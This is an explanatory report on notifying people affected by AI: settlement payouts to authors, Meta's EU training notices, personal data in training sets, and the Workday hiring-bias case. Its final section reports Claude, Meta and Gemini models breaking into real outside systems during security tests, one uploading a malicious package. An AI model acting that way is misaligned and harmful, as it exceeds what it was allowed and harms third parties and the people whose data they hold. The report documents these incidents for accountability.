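Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. JND then had to work out how to divide the payment for each book. For most books other than textbooks, the default is half for the author and half for the publisher, but either can ask for a different split to match their contract. Authors who own all the rights get the full amount.

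In September, JND told claimants who else had claimed their books and what share each had asked for. Many authors discovered that their publishers had claimed the full share. Writer Beware listed these publishers, including a surprising number of university presses. Some publishers said they had selected 100% by mistake, and JND began correcting their claims. Authors who had filed could compare the figures and object. Those relying on their publisher to claim for them were probably less likely to notice a mistake, which is a weakness of paying people who don't respond.

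JND extended the period for resolving disagreements from 30 to 60 days. *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026) described seven books that the online portal still showed as disputed even after author and publisher had submitted the same split. In November Powers also complained that the payment notice put so much emphasis on how to disagree that it seemed to require a reply, although it told people who agreed with the figures to do nothing.

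JND planned to send the first payments in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. These covered only undisputed works, at $2,203.56 each, or about 70% of the total. An author splitting this equally with a publisher would get about $1,100. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported that money had started to arrive by 28 November, but there is no reliable count of the works or people paid.

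The remaining 30% depends on Anthropic's last deposit, which is due within 30 days of its November stock market flotation. The Authors Guild expects JND to pay in December for books with simple errors. A court-appointed official will settle disputes that the owners can't resolve themselves. The lawyers must file an account of the distribution within 21 days of substantially completing the payments. That account, on the court's standard form, should finally include an official claims rate for people as well as works.

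## Telling people that their personal data was used in training

The lawyers in the Anthropic case could trace authors through publishers, copyright registrations and ISBNs. Ordinary people's posts and photographs have no such records, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, could at least message its own users.

### Meta's two billion messages

In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that it would soon train AI on their public posts, photos and captions. Within about three weeks it had sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails linking to an objection form, according to Meta's *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (2024). The privacy group noyb (2025) says Meta has at least 274 million users in the EU, which would mean roughly seven messages per user, or fewer if Meta also counted messages to Europeans outside the EU.

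9to5Mac reported that Meta's 2024 email told users, "If your objection is honoured, it will be applied from then on", which left them unsure whether Meta would accept an objection. The legal scholar Pesch wrote in *AI hot mess* (2025) that Meta had hidden the objection form so well that media outlets and content creators shared step-by-step guides to finding it. noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the EU's supervision of Meta, also raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June 2024.

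Meta tried again in April 2025, with training due to start on 27 May. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) promised another round of notifications and emails, and said the company would honour the objections it had already received. The DPC (2025) credited Meta with a simpler form that worked inside the apps, a longer notice period, and information on making old posts private, which also keeps them out of training. According to Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026), the form takes about a minute to fill in, and people don't have to give a reason. Norway's data protection authority reports that Meta says it accepts every objection, which is more than the GDPR requires.

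The form is only available to people in certain regions. Cole tried to use it from an American account through a London internet connection and got an error page saying so (*If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, 2026).

Norway's consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), complained that Meta had presented 27 May as a deadline, although the GDPR lets people object at any time. In *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), Datenschutz Hamburg told users that they could still object once training began. The date still mattered, because an objection stops only future use. Someone who first heard about the training in July could keep her photographs out of later training, but not out of the training Meta had already done.

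Even so, Pesch thinks Meta gave its users more control than its rivals did. X users mostly learned from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default, and LinkedIn reportedly began training before it updated its privacy policy.

Meta was less open with its business customers. In October 2026 it changed its commercial terms so that it could use content from websites connected to their accounts. Cole describes the change as buried, and the journalism site Nieman Lab was the first to report it. After a backlash, Meta postponed the new terms by three weeks and removed the word "train" from a list of permitted uses. Digi.no reported that several Norwegian media companies then won a court order that stops Meta from applying the change until the courts make a final ruling on whether it is lawful.

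### Who noticed

The best evidence on how many users noticed Meta's messages comes from noyb, one of the company's opponents. It commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany and published the results in August 2025. Of those surveyed, 27% had never heard of Meta's plans. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.

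These figures are much better than the 14% open rate for settlement emails in the FTC's sample. But the survey measured whether people remembered a message, not whether they opened it, and some who had read about the training in the news may have wrongly recalled a message from Meta. News coverage probably informed many of those who missed the messages, since 73% had heard of the plans. Awareness would probably be lower for a developer that attracts less publicity.

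Among users over 60, 48% remembered being told, compared with 21% of those aged 16 to 30. Younger people may get so many notifications that one more makes little impression, so an in-app message isn't necessarily the best way to reach them.

noyb was considering a class action against Meta when it published the survey, so its use of the results deserves some care. It estimated that 68.5 million people in the EU never learned about the training. That is 25% of 274 million, while the 27% in the survey would give 74 million. Both figures assume that users elsewhere were as well informed as Germans. The finding that about a quarter of German users missed such a large campaign is more reliable than either estimate.

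Only 7% of those surveyed wanted Meta to use their data for AI training, but the other 93% wouldn't necessarily all object, because some of them may not care. The DPC required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, but the DPC's statement doesn't include the number of objections. If EU users objected at the same 1.9% rate as the people Bisnode informed, Meta would have received about 5.2 million objections and could still have trained on the public posts of 98% of its adult users.

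### What the German courts decided

In May 2025 a consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training before it began. The court refused. It found that Meta's emails explained the plan clearly enough for an average user, that the form was easy to use, and that about six weeks was long enough to decide.

The notices affected whether the training was lawful. The judges thought users could have expected AI training only on material posted from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had announced in its first campaign. They allowed Meta to use older posts largely because users could object or make those posts private, but someone who never hears about the training can't do either. noyb's survey came out after the ruling, so the judges didn't know how many people said they had missed the news.

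This was a fast-track ruling based on what seemed likely. Pesch criticises the evidence behind it. The court relied on statements from a Meta manager that, according to two people at the hearing, did not meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. His statement about the objection form covered only the version in use at the time, although faults in an earlier version could have made some objections ineffective. Pesch also thinks the judges gave too much weight to a one-page DPC press release issued the night before the hearing.

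In August 2025, a second German court rejected a request to stop the training. The Dutch foundation SOMI had waited too long to seek an emergency order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) reported that SOMI brought a collective action in February 2026 seeking damages for German users. A complaint to the Irish regulator was still pending in November. The courts have therefore not finally settled whether a message and an objection form are enough.

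### People in other people's posts

Meta's form covers only what the account holder posts. If a woman objects but her brother doesn't, Meta can still train on his public photographs of her. Tobias Judin of the Norwegian data protection authority told Digi.no that it is almost impossible for people to be sure that Meta isn't using their data, even if they object and delete their accounts.

The same problem affects people who never had an account, including children. According to PPC Land, the second German court found that Meta's training inevitably captures children's data when adults post about them. The Cologne court noted that schools, nurseries and businesses could not use the objection form for their own accounts. It still allowed the training because it considered the effect on such people fairly small, given safeguards such as removing identifying details.

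Private conversations can raise the same difficulty. In September 2025 Meta's objection page said the company did not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. The person who wrote a shared message may not know this, even though the person who shared it may.

A platform could reduce the problem by asking users to notify the people in their photographs, or by letting those people object to a particular post.

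### Names without addresses

A developer working with scraped data has to find the people in it before it can notify them. Software can recognise email addresses and phone numbers by their format, and can pick out likely names in text and faces in images. Usernames are harder to detect, because one like "nightgardener" looks like any other word unless the scraper kept the label showing that it was an account name.

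Audits of public datasets have found a lot of personal data. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) searched several large text collections for contact details. It estimated that C4, a cleaned-up web crawl with about 365 million documents, contained 7.6 million email addresses and nearly 20 million phone numbers. Even if each email address came from a different document, about 98% of the documents would contain no email address.

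Hong and colleagues audited about 0.1% of a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and found passports, credit cards and driving licences. They also estimated that the dataset's automatic blurring had missed around 102 million faces. For *Brazil: Children's Personal Photos Misused to Power AI Tools* (2024), Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned images, and found 170 photographs of Brazilian children. Some of the captions or web addresses gave the child's name.

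These counts can't be converted into an identification rate, because one person's email address may appear a thousand times and a photograph of a crowd may show a hundred people. Many of the email addresses also belong to shops or to employees who have since left.

A name alone is even less useful for sending a letter. If a scraped article mentions a Maria Silva, the developer has to work out which of the many people with that name it concerns and where she lives now. A letter sent to the wrong person could reveal something private about her.

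### Can the model reveal whose data it saw?

If the developer won't say what data it used, someone can try testing the finished model. The usual method is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to predict text they were trained on more accurately than unfamiliar text, so the tester measures how well the model predicts someone's post and ideally compares the result with that of similar models trained without that post.

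It is difficult to test whether a model was trained on a particular text, because a model can easily predict a common sentence even if that copy of it wasn't in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders usually can't establish how often a test wrongly indicates that a text was used. To do that, they would need to know how the same model would have behaved if it had been trained without the text, and they can't retrain it to find out.

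*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports tests run under much better conditions. The researchers trained many comparison models with up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The tests did better than chance, but their accuracy remained limited in realistic settings. For many individual texts, random variation in training changed the result so much that it was no better than a coin toss.

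A test can therefore provide evidence about a whole collection while being poor evidence about one person. Suppose a developer trained on posts by 10,000 out of 100,000 people, and a test detects 20% of those 10,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 90,000. The test would flag 2,000 people correctly and 900 wrongly. If everyone flagged were notified, 31% of the notices would be false, and 8,000 people whose posts were used would not be told.

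Word-for-word reproduction of someone's data is stronger evidence that the model was trained on it. Pesch notes that researchers have extracted personal contact details and long passages of text from several models. If a model repeatedly produces a long, unusual post that its author never published anywhere else, training is the most likely explanation. A short biography is less convincing, because models also invent facts about people. Failing to extract a post doesn't show that the developer never used it.

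CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) suggests that developers of generative models prepare a set of queries for checking what a model has memorised about someone who asks. If the developer can neither confirm nor rule out that the model memorised her data, CNIL recommends telling her so. That answer gives her little help in deciding whether to complain.

### Letting people look themselves up

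Searching the training data is a far more reliable way to find someone's personal data than questioning the model. If people can search for their own data, the developer doesn't have to find them.

Several public tools already work this way. In 2022, the start-up Spawning launched Have I Been Trained?, which let people search LAION-5B with words or an image and ask developers to leave their work out. By March 2023, Spawning had registered opt-outs for about 80 million artworks. Most came in bulk through partner platforms, so organisations with large catalogues could respond for many people at once, as in the Anthropic settlement. A *Washington Post* tool from 2023 let readers check whether a website was in C4. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and its OLMoTrace tool can match passages in a model's answers to documents in that data.

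These tools search only the datasets they index, and most leading developers don't publish their training data. A person searching LAION-5B can therefore learn whether their data is in that public collection, but not whether it was used to train the latest commercial chatbot. Even a match doesn't prove that a particular developer trained on the item, because developers filter the datasets they download. Searching for a common name may also return thousands of results about other people.

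People also have to know that the tool exists and suspect that their data might be in it. Authors had professional associations and a possible $3,000 payment to encourage them to search. Someone who once posted on a gardening forum has little reason to search for herself in every new dataset. A single search across many developers' data would help, as would automatic alerts when a new dataset contains a match.

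But a public search engine for personal data could also cause harm. A stalker could use it to find a victim's old posts or address. Limiting searches to web addresses, or making people prove that they control an account before they see results, would reduce this danger.

Under the GDPR's right of access, people can privately ask a developer for a copy of the data it holds about them and for any available information about its source. CNIL says scrapers must keep the addresses of the pages they copied to answer such requests. These addresses could partly solve the problem of deleted usernames. A forum user whose pseudonym is missing from the dataset could point to the page where she posted, and the developer could look for text from that page. She would still have to send a separate request to every developer that might have scraped the page.

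### Two campaigns without a contact list

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign about ChatGPT on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The campaign had to explain to both users and non-users of ChatGPT how OpenAI collected data for training and how they could object or have their data corrected or deleted.

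A broadcast campaign is much more likely to reach the people affected than a page on OpenAI's website, but listeners can't learn from a radio advertisement which of their posts a developer used. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the regulator's decision in March 2026. The order therefore shows how far a regulator thought notice should go, but not how many people would have responded.

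Clearview AI's settlement in the United States offered people a stake in the company. Clearview had scraped billions of photographs from social media and other websites to build a face search engine, which it sells mainly to police. Because it had no contact list for the people in the photographs, the parties relied on advertising and a website to find the class, which potentially included almost anyone in the country with a photograph online.

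Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so it agreed to give the class a 23% stake, estimated to be worth $51.75 million. Claimants would get money if the company was sold or went public, or if a court-appointed representative sold the stake or chose a share of revenue instead. A federal judge in Chicago approved the deal in March 2025 over the opposition of 22 states and the District of Columbia, and objectors appealed.

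The value of each claim depends on how many people file. If the class has 100 million members and they file at the roughly 0.3% rate in the *Brooks* case, 300,000 people would share the stake. They would receive an average of about $170 each before legal fees, although the settlement gives residents of some states larger shares. If all 100 million filed, the average would be about 50 cents.

Opting out can be difficult when a company has only people's faces. In an earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed in 2022 to let Illinois residents block their faces from its search results and to spend $50,000 advertising this option. To use it, people had to upload a photograph of themselves to Clearview. Many people will understandably refuse to do that, though there may be no other practical way to find their faces.

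### What a notified person can obtain

A person's options depend on whether she learns about the use of her data before or after training. CNIL treats requests about a training dataset separately from requests about the finished model, because a developer can delete a record from a dataset far more easily than from a model.

| Remedy | What it can achieve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Objection before training | Keeps the person's identified data out of the model | Other people's posts about her |
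| Removal from the dataset | Keeps the data out of later models trained on the corrected dataset | Models already trained, and copies of the dataset held by others |
| Output filter | Stops a service from showing some information | What the model itself has learned |
| Retraining | Replaces the model with one trained without her data | Old versions still in use |

A person who objects before training starts needs only a working objection form and a way for the developer to match it to her data. In its notice, Datenschutz Hamburg (2024) therefore urged users to object before Meta's first planned start date, warning that the company couldn't simply reverse the training afterwards.

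After collection, people can ask the developer to remove their data from the dataset. CNIL lists compromising photographs and things someone wrote online as a child as examples of good reasons to object. People can also correct false labels the developer has attached to their data. If the developer has shared the dataset, it must normally tell the recipients about corrections and deletions. CNIL recommends recording who downloads a dataset and requiring them by contract to apply these changes. Neither measure can do much about copies already downloaded anonymously.

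A request about the model is harder to satisfy. During training, each item slightly changes numbers throughout the model, and developers generally can't tell whose data caused which changes, so there is no single entry to delete. Whether the GDPR applies to the model also depends on whether someone could reasonably extract personal data from it.

Where the GDPR does apply, CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) makes retraining the default remedy if the developer still has the training data. The developer can handle requests in batches, but should normally retrain within three months. It can avoid retraining by showing that the cost would be disproportionate to the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure. The developer of a large model will therefore probably not have to retrain it over one harmless forum post. The rule could encourage developers to delete their training data early,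 since they can't retrain a model on data they no longer have.

Removing data from the dataset may still help in time, because developers regularly replace their models. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade from its models. CNIL recommends telling people when a change to the dataset won't immediately affect the model. Otherwise, someone told that the developer had deleted her data could reasonably think the data was gone from the model too.

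When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL suggests filters that stop a service from revealing personal data. It prefers filters that use general rules to detect such data, rather than a list of blocked names. Blocking by name can also affect the wrong people. In late 2024 ChatGPT broke off its answers when they were about to include certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor about whom it had made false statements. This protected him from further mistakes but also affected anyone else called Brian Hood.

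Researchers are also developing machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the effect of particular data without retraining the whole model. The EDPB says unlearning could replace filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee deletion. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) explains that even successful removal may disappoint people, because a model could still infer a fact about someone from other sources or repeat it when a user includes it in a question.

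CNIL wants developers to require their customers by contract to use updated versions, but that won't remove copies already downloaded by people who have no contract with the developer. Someone who objects after a model's release may only be able to keep her data out of the next version.

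## Telling people judged or harmed by a deployed AI system

Job applicants are generally easier to contact than people in scraped photographs because they give their names and email addresses to the organisation that judges them. The age discrimination case against Workday shows that this advantage can disappear. Although Workday hosts the applications, the plaintiffs' lawyers ended up looking for applicants through advertisements on social media.

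### How the Workday notice ended up on social media

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin let this claim proceed in July 2024, partly because some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his applying. That timing suggests nobody read the application, though an employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could produce an equally fast rejection. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools aren't trained to use or identify age, race or disability.

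In May 2025 Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval to an opt-in group of people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. The group includes only people whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless Workday rejected the application automatically.

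Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in that period, but Lin didn't accept the number of people as a reason to withhold notice. She wanted the parties to contact people individually and thought they probably could. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to.

Compiling a mailing list also required deciding what counted as a failure to recommend an applicant. One of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The list would be fairly short if only "low" counted, but it could include most of the people the tool rated if "good" counted too. Lin left the parties to negotiate which ratings to count.

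By August they were working on a way for applicants to identify themselves. The plaintiffs proposed letting people pick from a list of all the employers that used Workday. Workday called this "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers and warned that it could hurt its own competitive position, HR Dive reported. Lin accepted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025) that revealing the list might harm Workday, so applicants would have to type in employers' names. Because only Workday wanted this change, she made it pay for the extra work of matching typed names to real companies. Workday also had to supply common misspellings.

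*Order re Opt-In Plan* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) set out three stages. An applicant first filled in an online form naming every employer to which she had applied through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator then compared her answers with a list of employers that had used the AI features. She could join the lawsuit if at least one matched. If none did, the administrator told her that she couldn't join at present but could ask the plaintiffs' lawyers to take up her case with the court. The parties would not ask employers whether the AI had recommended her until the third stage, when the plaintiffs would have to show that it hadn't.

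The plaintiffs also had to pay for the notice, which would run for 60 days on social media and not on Workday's platform. The order gives no reason for leaving out the platform, although Lin had mentioned posting the notice there in May as a possible fallback. A notice on the platform would have gone to people who had certainly applied through Workday, and in-app notifications worked well in the Facebook face recognition case. But applicants often reach Workday's software through an employer's own website, and few employers would want to advertise a discrimination lawsuit there.

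### Fifteen thousand out of how many?

Lin approved the notice plan on 2 December 2025. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to submit their forms, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. If the 60 days ended on that date, the advertisements began around 6 January. More than 15,000 people joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

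The administrator had to tell the parties every week how many applicants it had found eligible and ineligible. Those counts would show how many people tried to join and how many the screening removed. But the order did not require the administrator to publish them, and the 15,000 covers only people who passed the screening.

Calculating a response rate also requires the number of people notified, which the 1.1 billion rejections can't supply. That figure counts applications, including those from people under 40 and those to employers that never switched on the AI. Suppose each applicant sent ten applications, 40% of applicants were 40 or over, and the AI scored one in five of those older applicants without recommending them. The group would then have 8.8 million members, of whom 0.17% joined. At 50 applications each, it would have 1.76 million members and a rate of 0.85%. No evidence supports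 any of these assumptions, and even a correct total would include people who never saw an advertisement.

Joining was also harder than filing most settlement claims. An applicant had to remember more than five years of applications and work out which had gone through Workday. The notice had to include a warning that the employers she named would learn who she was. Someone still looking for work might reasonably prefer not to tell a dozen possible employers that she was joining an age discrimination lawsuit, so a low response would be poor evidence that few people felt wronged.

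People also had to decide whether to join before they knew whether the claim was valid. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts have read it that way. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026, the day before the deadline. Law360 reported that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. A later appeal could still end the claim for everyone who joined.

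### Workday's attempt to break up the group

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to undo her preliminary approval of the group. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, so Workday's objections are for now only one side's arguments.

Workday's main argument against the group is that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It also argues that recruiters made the decisions, that two companies built the three disputed features, and that each customer configured them for itself. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it. If Lin agrees to break up the group, members who want to continue would have to sue individually (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000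 Workday Claims*).

The plaintiffs' lawyers did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The screening checked only whether a person had applied to an employer that used the AI features, and employers were supposed to provide the individual scores later. The lawyers could argue that the screening was therefore never meant to prove that the AI had scored anyone. The missing evidence could mean that the AI didn't score these people, or that nobody has retrieved their scores. Since Lin put the burden of proof on the plaintiffs, the missing evidence hurts their case either way.

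Workday also points out that people who joined the lawsuit reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference. People join a lawsuit like this because employers keep rejecting them, so they would report many rejections whether software or a person screened them. A better test would compare how often the software recommended older and younger applicants for the same jobs. Workday has bias-testing data, but a judge ruled in mid-2026 that attorney-client privilege protects it.

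### One decision, three sets of records

The case is difficult partly because no one has the whole record of a rejection.

| | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor (Workday) | Which employers switched on AI features and, with their consent, the scores | The applicant's age and the employer's reasons |
| Employer | Whom it rejected, and perhaps whether a recruiter read the application | How the software produced a score |
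| Applicant | Her age, her qualifications and where she applied | Whether any software scored her |

Each party can also say that another should have kept or disclosed information. For example, a vendor that finds a fault may not be allowed to contact applicants, and the employer may not know about the fault.

Even with complete records, it may be impossible to tell who lost out. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 younger applicants but only 200 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. The older group seems to have lost 100 recommendations because of age. But the tool passed over 800 older applicants, and the records don't show which 100 of them it would otherwise have recommended. An honest notice would have to go to all 800, telling each of them that there was about a one in eight chance they had missed a recommendation because of the bias. This is much less satisfying than learning that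 Anthropic downloaded your book, and harder to turn into individual compensation.

### Who must be told by law

Some laws on deployed AI require organisations to tell the people affected, while others require a report only to officials.

| Law | Who gets the information | When | Starts to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | People subject to a high-risk system | When an organisation uses it to make or assist decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
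| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An affected person who asks | After a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | Within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or sooner for the gravest | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | 1 January 2026 |
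| New York's RAISE Act | A state oversight office | Within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Job candidates | At least ten business days before use | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act postponed Article 26(11) along with most of the other rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring software. Articles 73 and 86 are in a later chapter and kept their original date. But both apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk were also postponed, so both articles will probably have little effect before December 2027.

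Suppose the supplier of a hiring tool discovers in 2028 that the tool has been marking down older applicants. Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, employers should already have told applicants that they were using it. The supplier may have to report the fault to a national authority under Article 73, because the act counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. Neither article requires anyone to tell the rejected applicants about the fault. An applicant could ask the employer for an explanation under Article 86, but she would have little reason to do so years after a rejection unless she had heard about the fault in the news.

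In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect someone. Organisations must tell people that they make such decisions. Where the article allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That reasoning could make a hiring software vendor directly responsible to applicants, but only if the employer follows its scores closely.

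California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful AI models and focus on catastrophes. Under SB 53, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. The annual summaries it publishes are anonymised, so an injured person can't rely on this system to learn that a developer reported the incident that hurt her.

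American rules on hiring software mostly require notice before employers use the software. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 requires employers to disclose their use of AI in decisions such as hiring to applicants and employees. From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require companies to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. Connecticut's new law already stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. From October 2027, the law will also require notices to state a tool's purpose, its trade name and the kinds of data it uses.

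Early notice can help someone ask for another assessment or apply elsewhere, but it can't include mistakes that haven't happened yet. Early notice also depends on enforcement. A New York State Comptroller audit in December 2025 found New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective, partly because officials had misrouted complaints. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used a tool unlawfully for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. But an applicant who was never told about the tool is unlikely to complain that the notice was missing.

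A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, could extend an older American form of direct notice. Under federal consumer-reporting law, an employer who plans to reject an applicant because of an outside background report must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, argue that this law also applies to the profiles and scores Eightfold produces. HR Dive reports that the company allegedly used unverified third-party information to rank applicants by their "likelihood of success". If the plaintiffs win, an applicant could see such a report in time to correct it.

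### Explanations and second decisions

An explanation is most useful when it reveals a specific mistake. If the software missed a qualification because of an unusual CV layout, the applicant can point this out and ask the employer to look again. Discrimination is harder to detect this way. In the example with 2,000 applicants, each of the 800 older people could get a plausible explanation about skills or experience, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared the two age groups. Someone who can see everyone's results therefore also needs to test the system regularly.

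Human review can fail too. A recruiter who sees a low score before reading the application may accept the score without question. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, reviewers got no reason for the model's high risk scores. A reviewer who reads the application first, without the score, is more likely to notice that the software was wrong. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. The state replaced it with a revised law in May 2026, weeks before the original was due to take effect.

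A review can do less for a rejected job applicant if it comes late. An employer can reopen the application while the job is vacant, but six months later someone else has usually started work. The employer could still consider the applicant for its next vacancy or pay compensation. Benefit decisions are easier to correct because an agency can restore payments and send what it owes.

### When a model breaks into someone else's system

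Several AI models harmed, or could have harmed, outsiders in 2026 without making any decision about them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the cases publicly between 30 July and 9 September. In August, CNN reported a similar incident involving a Meta model, and in September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

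A developer that learns its model has been in an organisation's systems during a test should tell the organisation directly rather than rely on public disclosure. It should do this as soon as it knows and before publishing anything, because the organisation may need to change passwords or check for damage. The developer can usually identify the organisation from the test's records, and contacting one company takes almost no effort.

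The people whose data the company holds are harder to reach. The developer may not know whose records its model could see, and checking them would expose the data again. The company that holds the records can more easily identify these people and send any notices that breach laws require, much as OpenAI did after the breach at its supplier Mixpanel, but only if the developer tells it what the model opened or copied. In one of Anthropic's cases, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository's operators could remove the package and post a warning, but they may have no contact details for people who had already downloaded it.

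The new AI laws add little here. A break-in that injures nobody usually won't count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems on the market, so it normally wouldn't apply to a test of a general-purpose model. Another article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that report also goes to officials. Ordinary breach laws and contracts are likely to matter more for the owners of the affected systems and the people whose data they hold.

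### Records that would make later notice possible

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules are also postponed until December 2027 for hiring software.

Six months of logs would have been far too little in the Workday case. The group includes people who applied in September 2020, more than five years before the advertisements began. If employers and Workday had kept logs for only six months, the logs would have covered less than a tenth of that period. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would have covered about three-quarters of the period.

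For each application, a useful log would record the date, the job, the AI features in use, the software version and the score. It would also record whether a recruiter saw the score and what the employer decided. If an employer learned of a fault in the version used from March to June, the version number would let it notify only the people it assessed in those months.

Keeping more records for longer also gives thieves more to steal. Splitting the records can reduce this risk. The vendor would keep scores under record numbers, and each employer would keep the matching names and email addresses. If the vendor found a fault, it would send employers the affected record numbers, and they would contact the applicants. Neither the vendor nor the employers would need a central file of everyone who had looked for work.

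Age must be handled separately because employers often avoid asking about it, partly to prevent discrimination. Applicants could volunteer an age band, which recruiters would never see and an independent auditor would use only to test the software. Some would decline, so the results would be incomplete, but the auditor could still look for differences between age groups long before a lawsuit. Employers could then write to the people affected without asking them to remember where they had applied.
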